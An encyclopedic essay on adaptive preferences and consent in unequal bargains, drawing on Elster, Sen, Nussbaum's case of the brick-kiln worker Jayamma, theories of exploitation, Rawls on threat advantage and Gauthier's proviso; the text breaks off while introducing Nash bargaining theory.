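# Adaptive preferences and manufactured consent in bargains with much stronger agents

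## What are adaptive preferences?

An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed or lowered in response to restricted options, so that she comes to want what she can get. The political theorist Jon Elster popularized the term in the early 1980s, and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought the idea into debates about poverty, development and the position of women. The idea matters to any deal between a strong party and a weak one because most people treat willing consent as good evidence that a deal is acceptable, and some treat it as sufficient evidence. If the weaker party agrees because she has learned from a long run of bad offers to want little, her consent is weaker evidence, though how much weaker is disputed. Her position is even worse under manufactured consent, where the stronger party has helped shape what she believes or wants and so has produced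 the acceptance from which it benefits.

### A wage at a brick kiln

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, a book about what governments owe their citizens, returns several times to a labourer called Jayamma. For about forty-five years Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in the southern Indian state of Kerala. As Nussbaum recounts in the book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, she moved 500 to 700 bricks in an eight-hour day, twenty at a time, on a plank balanced on her head. She never earned more than five rupees a day. Men at the kilns typically did the same carrying for a while and then moved up to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, jobs that are lighter and safer and pay up to twice as much. The kilns never considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Jayamma did not protest. In Nussbaum's telling, she knew that this was how things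 were and would be, and she wasted no energy on being upset about it.

An economist would call Jayamma's wage a bargain, an arrangement in which two parties can both gain by agreeing but have opposed interests in how to split the gain. The *disagreement point* is what each of them has if they make no deal. Without Jayamma, the kiln owner would presumably have had another carrier. Without the kiln, she would have had construction or farm work, which came irregularly, while she had children to support and a husband who usually spent his whole income on himself. The kiln offered steadier employment, and she could take her children there to work with her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that casual work would have brought her three rupees on an average day. Then four, five or nine rupees at the kiln would all have been better for her than no deal, and nobody could tell from her turning up each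 morning which of these was a decent wage.

*Acceptance* means that a party says yes, whatever her reasons. Her *acceptance threshold* is the worst offer she would take rather than have no deal. Jayamma held to hers when, in her middle sixties, no longer able to carry bricks and with no other job to fall back on, she refused to go into domestic service. Her community thought such work degrading, and she added a political reason: "As a servant, your alliance is with a class that is your enemy." *Valid consent* is acceptance that gives the other party moral or legal permission because it was free and informed enough. A patient who signs a form under heavy sedation has accepted the operation but has not validly consented to it. *Fair terms* are a division of benefits and burdens that one could justify to both parties. Both parties may well accept terms that don't meet this standard.

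Economists have used the word *preference* in two ways. Paul Samuelson and his followers identified a preference with the choice that reveals it. In this sense, Jayamma preferred the kiln to her alternatives because she chose it, and there is nothing further to ask about what she wanted. Gary Becker and Sen, among others, use the word for a psychological state that lies behind a choice and, together with the person's beliefs, explains it. Nussbaum finds this second usage more promising. She argues that an action can be described in more than one way, so we have to know what the chooser was aiming at before we can even say whether two choices are consistent. Preferences can be adaptive only in the psychological sense, because a person's wants can shrink to fit her options only if they are distinct from her choices among those options.

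What Jayamma wanted, in that sense, is less certain than one would expect of a standard example. Nussbaum writes in the chapter on adaptive preferences that Jayamma did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad, but in the introduction that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" and sees no way of changing it. A woman who has given up asking for better pay has an adaptive preference if she has also stopped wanting it; otherwise she has an ordinary preference that is unlikely to be met. Possibly Jayamma thought the deal was a poor one for her but did not think anybody had wronged her, which would fit most of what Nussbaum reports. Her case still serves to explain the concept if we take it as the chapter presents it.

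### Wants that form without a person's awareness

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, finds he cannot reach them, and decides they were sour anyway. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains the mechanism Elster had in mind. A person who wants something she cannot have feels discomfort (cognitive dissonance) and escapes it by dropping the desire. She does this without deciding to or noticing, so the new preference presumably feels to her like any other.

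Elster aimed the fable at utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, keeping him away from them does not reduce his satisfaction, so a utilitarian has no grounds for complaint. But he thinks they are sour because he cannot reach them. Anyone who cites the fox's tastes to defend the distribution of grapes is therefore justifying the distribution by one of its own effects. A kiln owner who answered criticism of the wage by pointing to Jayamma's contentment would make the same mistake if her contentment came from years of being shut out of promotion.

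Plenty of respectable wants also fit the world, so Elster had to say what sets the adaptive ones apart. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and settled on one of them has learned something, and changes of that sort are likely to be irreversible. An adaptive preference goes back and forth with the circumstances, for the city when in the city and for the country when in the country. Someone who deliberately trains herself out of a desire, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, ends up with the same snug fit between wants and options as the fox, but she chose the process and can say why. Elster calls a preference autonomous when the person has reflected on it and has chosen or at least endorsed it. He also sets aside precommitment, in which people narrow their own options on purpose, and wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees her situation and leaves the desire alone.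 (The fox of the fable is oddly close to wishful thinking, since what he revises is a belief about grapes.)

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences, which nobody deliberately causes, from desires that someone else has induced by manipulating a person's psychology. Historical cases often blur this distinction. John Stuart Mill, whom Nussbaum treats as an important earlier writer on adaptive preferences, argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one" and had turned the whole force of education to that purpose. A girl brought up that way has adjusted to her options, and the people who gained from the adjustment arranged it.

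Elster also offered a test for screening out adaptive wants. In the passage that Nussbaum quotes, the test is whether the person was free to *do* otherwise, not whether she was free to *want* otherwise: if someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, and is also free not to do it, then her want "cannot be shaped by necessity". Passing the test shows that a want did not come from a lack of alternatives, but failing it does not show that it did. A man who has always loved solitude may go on loving it for his old reasons after a court sentences him to solitary confinement. A want that passes may also be non-autonomous for some other reason, since Elster claimed to exclude only "at least one kind" of non-autonomous want. For example, a shopper who is free to buy or not to buy passes even if an advertiser planted the wish to buy.

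Whether Jayamma passes the test depends on how we describe what she wants. If she wants to work at the kiln rather than leave, she passes, at least formally, because only her lack of good alternatives kept her there. If she wants to keep carrying rather than move up to moulding, she fails, because moulding was closed to her. The test doesn't specify which description to use, and an employer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer will prefer the broader one.

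Elster used the same reasoning to measure a person's freedom by the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. On this measure, nobody becomes freer by wanting less. Suppose that Jayamma wants to mould bricks at the kiln but is not allowed to. Moulding adds nothing to her freedom, because she is not free to do it. If she stops wanting to do it, she becomes more content, but her freedom stays the same because moulding still adds nothing to it.

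### Satisfaction as a measure of advantage

Sen worried that adaptive preferences distort measurements of well-being. Suppose an official tries to find out which of two groups is worse off by asking how satisfied they are. People who have had little for a long time will tend to look better off than they are because, in Sen's words as quoted by LibreTexts, what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and sick may still score well if he has learned to take pleasure in "small mercies". The error is likely to be largest where deprivation has lasted longest, so a government that sent help wherever it found dissatisfaction would tend to pass over people who had gone without for most of their lives.

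Sen's evidence is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Many of the respondents were widows and widowers. According to Nussbaum, 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regarded as the more subjective term. Yet widows in India tend to be particularly deprived in basic health and nutrition. Sen concluded that "quiet acceptance of deprivation" had affected how much dissatisfaction the women expressed, and that a utilitarian who adds up dissatisfaction endorses this distortion.

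It is hard to believe that these widowers were eighteen times as likely as the widows to be unwell, but the survey supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. In Nussbaum's account, the claim that the widows were in poor health is based on the condition of widows in general, not on medical examinations of these women. She also notes that some of the gap may come from the men, since people used to care and pampering may feel unusually discontented once the person who provided it is gone. And a rating of one's own health is a judgement, which is not quite the same as a want. A woman might call her health good because everyone she knows is as thin as she is, and still want very much to eat more. None of this much weakens Sen's argument, which requires only that what people report can differ greatly from their actual condition.

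Sen proposed looking at *capabilities*, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be, instead of satisfaction. If someone cannot get the nourishment she needs, that matters in itself, whether or not she minds. The official would therefore ask whether Jayamma could have learned to mould bricks, and whether she could stop work in old age and still eat, rather than whether she was content with five rupees. Jayamma could not have learned moulding. Nor could she rely on support in old age, because the village office refused her a widow's pension on the grounds that she had able-bodied sons, and the sons refused to support her.

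Sen's argument does not require Jayamma to have been irrational. It may have been sensible of her to stop fretting over a wage she could not change, but her contentment would still be a poor measure of how she was doing. Elster, by contrast, has to show that something went wrong in the way her wants changed. Sen's argument also extends beyond the assessment of individual lives. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) examines the role that people's perceptions of their own interests and contributions play in bargaining within households.

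### What the preference is for

Nussbaum accepts Sen's case for capabilities as the measure, and she also wants principles that citizens could hold their governments to, so she has to say which preferences deserve weight. She discusses Vasanti, a woman from Ahmedabad in Gujarat, alongside Jayamma. Vasanti's husband gambled, drank and became violent. He had a vasectomy for the local government's cash incentive and spent the money on drink. Vasanti stayed for years before returning to her own family. She started a small business sewing saris with a loan from her brothers, then repaid them by borrowing from the bank of the Self-Employed Women's Association, which offers poor women credit, education and a union. By the time Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month and spending much of her time helping other women report violent husbands to the police.

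Vasanti had adapted less deeply than Jayamma. She always thought the violence was painful and bad, and she wanted it to stop, but she accepted it as part of a woman's lot and did not think she had a right not to suffer it. According to the chapter, Jayamma lacked both the sense of a right and the discontent. So did a group of women whom Nussbaum met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but until a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum says such women had to come to see both that their situation was bad and that they were citizens with a right to a better one.

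This is a wide notion of adaptation. A missing belief about one's rights is not obviously a preference, and Nussbaum hedges when she writes of "the preference (if that's what we should call it)" to put up with abuse. A notion this wide needs a limit, or it will include every case in which someone comes to accept the facts. Children who would like to fly like birds drop the wish after a while and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum gave up her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and a man who stops growing at five feet four will normally give up on professional basketball. Each adjusts to an obstacle, much as the fox did, and there is usually no reason to wish the adjustment undone. In Nussbaum's view, the vassal who never aspired to political equality is different because people have a right to equality. That claim requires a theory of what people have a right to,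 and she finds none in Elster's psychology.

Nussbaum's own theory lists central human capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and practical reason. She sets a threshold for each and holds that truly human functioning is not available below it. Sen has given many examples of capabilities but never made such a list. Nussbaum considers a preference suspect when it is a preference to do without something on the list and injustice, ignorance, fear or blind habit has helped to form it. Robeyns, in the LibreTexts chapter, finds this much less systematic than the later definition by the philosopher Serene Khader. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and is one we do not think she would have formed in conditions that did.

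Several economists had hoped to do without a list by correcting people's preferences and then deferring to the corrected ones. John Harsanyi, for example, proposed to count a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Nussbaum sees a problem with the last condition. Vasanti's terror surely disqualifies her state of mind, and so does Jayamma's lifelong habit of thinking that women get less. But once Harsanyi requires freedom from fear, an absence of hierarchy and a sense of one's own worth, his supposedly neutral procedure contains a view of how people ought to live.

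Nussbaum reinforces the point with an example from the Self-Employed Women's Association, whose members make videos of women doing new and daring things. Poor women who watch them gain confidence and start to want more for themselves, which most readers will count as progress. Hardly anyone would call it progress if the videos had taught the same women to hide in the house all day, although the process that changed their wants might be much the same. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test can tell the good case from the bad one. If she is right, nobody can sort acceptable influence from unacceptable influence by its mechanism alone, without some judgement about what is worth wanting.

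An obvious objection is that such a judgement overrides the women it is supposed to help. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concedes that the list contains many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and some that many women do not pursue today. She answers that governments should secure each capability and let people decide whether to use it. For example, a society should make good health available to everyone but leave individuals free to neglect theirs. She claims only that this avoids the charge of paternalism "to some extent", and critics have challenged her on the paternalism that may remain.

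Nussbaum also gives people's actual desires some weight. She rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally, because it would leave Jayamma with the same low wage simply because Jayamma had put up with it. But she also rejects the view that what people want has no bearing on what is good for them. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back to living as before. By Elster's criterion, their new wants look more like learning than adaptation, since learning tends not to reverse.

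### Cases on which the accounts disagree

Elster objects to how a preference arose, Nussbaum mainly to what it is a preference for, and Sen to using it as a measure of how well someone is doing. They often condemn the same cases, but they differ over the short man who gives up on playing professional basketball. His new preference is suspect to Elster because the man formed it unconsciously in response to an obstacle. It doesn't trouble Nussbaum or Sen, since a career in professional sport is not one of the basic goods of life.

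A girl whose family has taught her from infancy that school is for boys, and who has never wished to go, presents the opposite pattern. On Nussbaum's reading, Elster's account does not cover her, because it requires that a person first want something and then stop wanting it. Sen's and Nussbaum's accounts both include lifelong habituation, and Nussbaum thinks most of the interesting cases involving women are of this sort. A third case is a nun who gives up property and comfort after years of reflection, with other lives open to her. Elster can call her preference autonomous. Nussbaum has no objection as long as the capabilities remain available to her. Sen would respect her choice but would not infer from her serenity that she was getting enough to eat.

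Each account undercuts a defence of the wage that the kiln owner might base on Jayamma's contentment. On Elster's account, her contentment cannot justify the wage if the closed promotions produced it. On Sen's, the owner cannot cite it as a sign that she was doing well, and on Nussbaum's, it carries little weight if she was content with less than she had a right to. It does not follow that the wage was unfair. Elster's argument removes one bad reason for thinking it fair but leaves open whether there are good ones, and Sen's brings in facts about Jayamma's life that someone would still have to weigh against the owner's side of the bargain. Nussbaum does call the wage structure unjust, but she bases this on her view of what women are owed, and would have reached the same verdict if Jayamma had complained for forty-five years.

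## What does accepting a deal show about the deal?

If Jayamma's contentment cannot justify her wage, the kiln owner may point out instead that she took the job. Her acceptance could be evidence for three claims: that she expected to do better with the deal than without it, that she validly consented to it, and that its terms were fair. The fact that both sides agreed to a deal usually shows only that both expected to gain from it.

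A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber expects to be better off than if he refused, and he is probably right. But he has not given the robber permission to keep the money. Handing over the wallet was better only in comparison with getting shot, and the robber created that threat.

A person can also validly consent to unfair terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) mentions a rich person who buys another rich person's yacht for an unfairly low price. Suppose the seller had a month to think about it, knew what similar yachts sold for, and took the first offer because he hates haggling. His consent allows the buyer to take the yacht, but the buyer still gets more than a fair share of the gain. Terms can also be fair without consent, as when a thief takes a bicycle and leaves its full price on the owner's doorstep.

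Even if a person expects to benefit from a deal, that shows little about the deal, because almost any offer beats a bad enough disagreement point, as Jayamma's wage did. The person may also be mistaken, as victims of fraud are. Some people accept without comparing the deal with anything else. For example, a woman who grew up believing it was not her place to refuse might accept a deal she would otherwise have turned down.

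### The case for trusting acceptance

The economist Milton Friedman held that both parties benefit from an exchange if it is voluntary and informed. Peter (2004), in *Choice, Consent, and the Legitimacy of Market Transactions*, finds this view widespread among economists and traces the weight they put on free choice to two sources. Utilitarians value free choice because it helps people get what they want, and libertarians value it for its own sake, as protection from interference by others.

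The utilitarian argument depends on the parties knowing more than outsiders about what the deal is worth to them. Suppose someone who has bought a new television would sell the old one for anything above $50, and a neighbour who has just moved into an empty flat would pay up to $100 for it. If they settle on $75, each gains $25. An outsider could not have discovered either limit by inspecting the television, because the limits depend on the circumstances of the buyer and seller. If he thinks the neighbour overpaid, it is probably because he doesn't know what the neighbour wanted it for.

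Refusing to honour the weaker party's acceptance may also leave her worse off. She accepted poor terms because her alternatives were poor, and cancelling the deal does not improve those alternatives. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing such deals may end up "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". The danger is greatest for the people whose consent looks most doubtful, since they tend to have the worst alternatives.

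Adaptive preferences weaken the first argument much more than the second. A person who has never had the chance to do better work may know exactly what she wants and still be a poor judge of what would be good for her. But her disagreement point, what she would have without the deal, is just as bad even if she has stopped minding it. If a regulator closes down her job on the grounds that she has learned to want too little, she loses income and her wants stay the same.

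Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, held that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, as long as there was no fraud or duress. Peter's own objection is that people choose from a set of alternatives, and choosing one of them is not consenting to whatever determined the set. Someone who sells a kidney to pay off a debt has agreed to the operation and the price, but not to the arrangements that left her with nothing else worth selling.

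Peter accepts that nobody chooses all the constraints they live under, and that almost anyone can imagine a better deal. If disliking one's constraints were enough to undo consent, hardly any consent would count, so she needs a way to tell which constraints matter. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought it depended on whether the people who limited someone's options had a right to act as they did. Peter finds this circular, because the existing system of rights then decides what counts as consent, and no dissent can count against that system. For Serena Olsaretti, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. David Zimmerman calls an offer coercive only if the person would prefer taking it to staying in her current situation, but would much prefer to have started from a different one.

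Peter thinks any such test must draw on moral ideas about freedom, equality or justice, and she takes hers from John Rawls. Rawls holds that consent to an institution binds people only if the background conditions are just. Peter adds that people face politically significant coercion when their constraints prevent them from acting on principles they endorse and they accept no justification for those constraints. A worker who must put up with bad conditions purely because of discrimination faces this kind of coercion, whereas someone who dislikes a labour law but accepts the procedure that produced it does not.

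Several of these tests depend on the person's own attitudes, so someone with adaptive preferences can pass them. Suppose a worker has come to like a bad job. Her reason for taking it is not that she lacks an acceptable alternative, so her choice is voluntary by Olsaretti's test. If she no longer wishes she had started from a better position, the job counts as a genuine offer by Zimmerman's test. Peter's added condition has the same weakness wherever women have learned to accept discrimination as the natural order, and she notes that people often find such structures self-evident and do not question them. Rawls's requirement of just background conditions does not depend on the worker's attitudes, but it does require a theory of justice, much as Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences required a list of capabilities.

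### Exploitation that both sides agree to

In philosophy, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of her. Slavery does this by harming the victim. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the later debate, drew attention to a more puzzling kind of case, in which the victim consents and ends up better off. For example, a hiker lost in the desert pays a man $1,000 for a bottle of water and survives. She would have been much worse off without him, but most people still think he took unfair advantage of her.

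If the hiker values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for the water, she gains $999,000 from the sale and the seller gains at most $1,000. About 99.9% of the benefit goes to her, so if taking too large a share of the gain were what made a sale exploitative, she would be exploiting him. Wertheimer instead asked what the water would cost in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither party could exploit the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. With several sellers at the spot, the price would be far below $1,000. Wertheimer held that a price that passes this test is not exploitative, but that it "may or may not be a 'just price', all things considered".

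The test gives a sensible answer for the hiker because only she is vulnerable, and only that afternoon. It works less well when a whole group is in a weak position. Competition protects a woman who will carry bricks for very little if she is the only one in her district, because a second employer can profit by offering her more. But if all the women in the district have come to expect very little, plenty of them will work for low pay, and the competitive wage will itself be low. Wertheimer's hypothetical market removes the single buyer but leaves people's wants unchanged. This may be one way to understand the philosopher Ruth Sample's complaint, reported in Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, that the criterion is conservative.

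If exploitation can benefit its victim, it is hard to say why anyone should object to it. According to the *non-worseness claim*, a deal between A and B cannot be morally worse than no deal if A has a right not to deal with B at all, and the deal benefits both, has the consent of both and leaves no one else worse off. For example, a man who drives into a disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices does more for the people there than a man who stays at home. Since hardly anyone blames the man who stays at home, it seems odd to blame the seller.

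Most writers on exploitation reject the claim, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. One could keep the comparison but conclude instead that offering no deal is worse than we thought. This is convincing when B is drowning and A has a boat, because A plausibly has a duty to help and so has no right to walk away. It is less convincing for an employer, who normally has no duty to hire anyone.

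A more general reply is that a right to refuse a deal doesn't include a right to make any deal one likes. An employer may decide not to hire, but if he does hire, he may not pay women less than men for the same work, even if the women would rather have the lower wage than no job. On this view, some rules about how to treat the people one deals with hold even when breaking them would leave everyone better off than no deal. Hughes, in *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, argues that even people who think managers should serve their shareholders ought to accept such rules against exploitation.

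The claim also covers only two options, this deal and no deal, and there are usually more. The encyclopedia entry describes an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker's labour. She needs $2 to subsist, has nowhere else to go and accepts $3. Of the $8 that the arrangement creates, he keeps $7 and she gets $1. The deal is better for her than no deal, but so is a wage of $6 or $9, and he would still profit at either. If he is the only employer around, a law against paying less than $6 would probably get her $6. In a competitive industry with thin margins, the same law might cost her the job. So whether forbidding a bad deal helps the weaker party depends on how much more the stronger party could offer, and the weaker party's acceptance doesn't show how much that is.

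Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends a view that many people seem to hold, that an employer can wrong a worker by paying her too little even though outsiders should leave the arrangement alone because she consents to it and benefits from it. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, thinks this does not settle the debate, because defenders of low wages also rely on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation is a fault of defective markets. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, by contrast, argues that there is good reason to think the consent is valid in many standard examples, and that if valid consent makes an act permissible, many of those deals are not wrong.

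Faraci's position seems the most promising of these for deals with people who have learned to want little. It lets us respect the worker's acceptance without taking it to settle whether the wage is wrong. But it needs an account of what makes the wage wrong, and if that account refers only to bargaining between people with the wants and alternatives they happen to have, it will face a problem Rawls identified in the 1950s.

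### Threat advantage

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to work out a fair division of playing time between Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, who disturb each other when they play. Each would like to play alone. If they cannot agree, Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would hurt Luke more than himself. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

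Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less. If Luke minded it less, the advantage would pass to him. Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He also imagined Matthew as a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. By Braithwaite's method, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes.

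Rawls accepted that game theory could describe how two self-interested musicians bargain, and that they might end up with something like 26 evenings and 17. He denied that game theory could tell us what is fair if we take both the preferences and the relative positions of the parties as given. Preferences matter here because Matthew's whole advantage comes from what he happens to like. He is no richer than Luke and has no hold over him.

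The parties' positions can distort a bargain in the same way. The encyclopedia entry on exploitation describes a tourist who must sell her phone at once because a thief has emptied her hotel room. Given time, she might get $1,000 for it, but she can find only one buyer now, and he will pay no more than $200. Any formula that divides the gain from this trade will give a low price, because it takes her situation after the theft as its starting point.

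Rawls proposed that people settle on principles before they know the particular cases those principles will cover. Each would then choose as if his enemy were going to assign him his place. If musicians had to agree on a rule for sharing evenings before they knew their instruments or how they felt about noise, they would presumably not choose one that rewarded whoever turned out to mind noise least. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later, broader version in which Rawls wanted a fair agreement on society's basic principles to exclude advantages that come from political power, wealth, native endowments and historical accident.

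This is a lot to exclude, and a strong party who could get better terms by using his advantages might ask why he should agree to it. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to give him a reason based only on his own interests.

### Gauthier's masters and slaves

David Gauthier's theory derives morality from a bargain among self-interested people who know who they are and what they own. They have reason to be disposed to keep fair agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them, because otherwise others will not cooperate with them. In his story of the masters and slaves, even people with this disposition have no reason to keep the agreement.

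Suppose a group of masters holds a group of slaves by force. The masters have to pay for overseers and the slaves suffer beatings, so both groups could gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves agreed to keep serving voluntarily. With invented numbers, say the slaves produce 12 units of goods. The masters take 10 and spend 3 on overseers, which leaves them 7. The slaves keep 2, but the beatings are as bad for them as losing 1 unit, which leaves them the equivalent of 1. Ending the coercion produces a total gain of 4 units. If the two groups split it equally, the masters will have 9 and the slaves 3, and both accept the deal.

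Then the overseers leave, and the former slaves reconsider the deal. They are handing over 9 units of their own produce to people who do nothing for them. Keeping 3 units looked good compared with keeping 1, but they were left with 1 only because the masters were using force, and the masters have stopped. They can now walk away and keep all 12, so they have no reason to go on serving. The masters can hold them to the bargain only by bringing back the overseers.

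The slaves' acceptance showed that they expected to gain, as they did, but not whether they had reason to respect the terms, since coercion had set the point from which they were bargaining. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's principle that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Splitting the saving equally was a reasonable enough procedure, but it started from the coerced position of 7 and 1.

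Gauthier therefore had to say where bargaining should start. He rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever people end up with when they do not cooperate, because that lets the masters keep the proceeds of force. He also rejected John Harsanyi's threat point, roughly what each side would have if both carried out their most effective threats. He instead proposed a condition called the *proviso*, adapted from Nozick's reading of John Locke. Nobody may bring to the bargain what he gained by making others worse off than they would have been in his absence. Without the masters, the slaves would have had their 12 units, so the bargaining should start there. If the masters have something useful to offer, such as tools or training, the two sides can still agree on a price for it.

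The proviso corrects starting positions that one party has improved at the other's expense, which removes much of the advantage a strong party gets from force or threats. It doesn't help people whose poverty the other party didn't cause. In *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*, Ripstein quotes Gauthier's example of a rich man who feasts while a poor woman starves. If she would have starved without him, he has not made her worse off, so the proviso lets him count his whole fortune as part of his starting position.

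The proviso also helps little when the weaker party's preferences have adapted. Suppose the slaves' grandchildren have come to see service as their proper place and to want it. When the overseers leave, they stay. The bargain would have collapsed with their grandparents, but it now holds without coercion, so its stability is no longer evidence of fairness. Even if somebody enforces the proviso, which entitles the grandchildren to start from 12 units, they are free to trade most of those units for the satisfaction of serving the masters' families, and by their own standards they will have done well.

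The difficulty is that Gauthier measures gain and loss by what each person prefers, so a change in someone's preferences also changes what counts as making her worse off. He requires that the preferences be considered, meaning stable under experience and reflection, which would rule out passing moods and obvious mistakes. But the grandchildren have never lived any other way, and their preferences may be stable because their experience is so limited. Rawls objected to taking both preferences and positions as given, and Gauthier's proviso corrects only the positions.

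### What would she accept under better conditions?

If we cannot rely on what a person accepts, we might ask what she would accept in better circumstances. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. Wertheimer imagines a competitive market with rival buyers and sellers, and Gauthier imagines a bargain made after one side has returned what it took from the other. Rawls goes further and imagines an agreement on principles that people cannot tailor to their own circumstances.

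Asking what someone would have accepted in better conditions lets us criticise a deal that nobody involved is complaining about. Suppose the worker on $3 an hour would have held out for $7 if she'd had savings and known what her work was worth to the employer. That is more informative than her acceptance of $3, and it identifies what was wrong with the conditions she accepted under. The question also lets us say that some deals with very poor people are fine. If she would have taken the same wage with money in the bank and three other offers, her poverty probably isn't the reason she took it.

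But someone has to choose which better conditions to imagine. Peter's point that almost anyone can imagine a better deal applies here too, since the worker might also have refused $7 if she had been rich. Savings and information seem relevant, while a large inheritance does not, but that judgement already contains a view about what she is owed. Nussbaum made the same objection to Harsanyi's "true" preferences.

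There may be no single answer to what a worker would want if her preferences had not adapted to her circumstances. We can estimate fairly well what she would do if she had a month's savings, because she would still be much the same person. It is harder to say what she would want if she had gone to school, learned a trade and grown up among women who expected equal pay, because she might have had any of several quite different lives, with different wants in each. The deeper the adaptation goes, the more of her history we have to change to remove it, and the less we learn about the woman who is actually taking the job.

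Finally, hypothetical consent does not give anyone permission. If I would have agreed to have my house painted for £2,000, a painter who does it while I am on holiday still cannot simply send me the bill. Posner, however, argued that we should accept hypothetical consent to institutions because there is no practical way to get everyone's express consent. According to Peter, Posner would infer this consent from past choices, for example by calculating people's gains from existing supply and demand. If institutions had taught people to expect little before they made those choices, anyone using this method will conclude that they approve of those institutions.

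A hypothetical refusal is safer to rely on, provided that we use it to criticise the terms and not to cancel the deal. If the worker would have refused $3 under conditions that both she and her employer could recognise as reasonable, he has a reason to pay her more. But she still needs the job in the meantime, and her hypothetical refusal is no reason to take it away from her.

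## How does wanting less change what a bargainer gets?

Jayamma's modest wants make her wage hard to judge, and they may also have helped to set it. Most theories of bargaining imply that someone who cares less about her share will get a smaller one, but they differ over how much smaller. Several ways of wanting little also sound alike but have quite different effects.

### Sen's three claims

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen makes three claims about how husbands and wives divide work, food and medical care. Each claim gives the direction of an effect, other things being equal, but not its size.

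On Sen's account, a person gets a worse deal if her disagreement point is worse, meaning that she would be worse off if cooperation broke down. A woman with small children and no schooling, for example, has more to fear from a separation than her husband has. A person also gets a worse deal if she gives little weight to her own well-being when she thinks about her interests. Sen mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Finally, a person gets a worse deal if others think she contributes less to the family's prosperity. Perceived contribution tends to follow the cash a person brings in. Time-use studies found women doing very large amounts of work even where people thought their economic contribution was modest.

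The claim about well-being comes closest to adaptive preferences. Sen wrote that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived", though the economist Bina Agarwal later questioned how often women fail to see their own interests. The claim about contributions can involve adaptation too, because the person who undervalues the work may be the one doing it. Maria Mies studied women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market. Their employers recruited them as housewives with time to spare, and the women came to regard lace-making as a supplement to their husbands' work. As a result, they could not bargain for a just wage. Sen adds that the same attitude lowered their share within the family. Zarina Bhatty found roughly the reverse among women in Allahabad who made crude cigarettes called beedis. Most had more money to spend and more say in spending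 it, and most said their families treated them better because of what they earned.

Sen also compared five regions of Africa and Asia, using figures for 1980. In Africa outside the north, women were 0.645 times as likely as men to be in "gainful" work, and their life expectancy was about 7% higher than men's. In southern Asia, they were 0.336 times as likely, and their life expectancy was about 1% lower. The regions ranked in almost the same order on both measures. The exception was northern Africa, which had by far the lowest ratio for work (0.158) but a higher ratio for life expectancy than southern Asia. Sen draws no definitive conclusion, and five regions that differ in many other ways would hardly support one.

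A job outside the home improves a woman's disagreement point, raises her perceived contribution and may make her more aware of her own interests, all at once. So even if the evidence is sound, we can't use it to work out how much of her gain comes from wanting more. To isolate that effect, we need a model in which only her wants change.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect from a bargain if they are equally skilled and know each other's tastes. Sen thought Nash's theory used too little information, since it leaves out perceived contributions and mistakes about one's own interests. These omissions make the theory a poor description of a family but convenient for isolating the effect of wants.

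Nash represents how much a person wants an outcome by a number, its *utility*, which he derives from her choices among gambles. Suppose a man wants a Buick but wants a Cadillac more, and getting nothing has a utility of zero. If he is indifferent between getting the Buick for certain and a coin toss between the Cadillac and nothing, the Buick has half the utility of the Cadillac. The size of the units is arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature.

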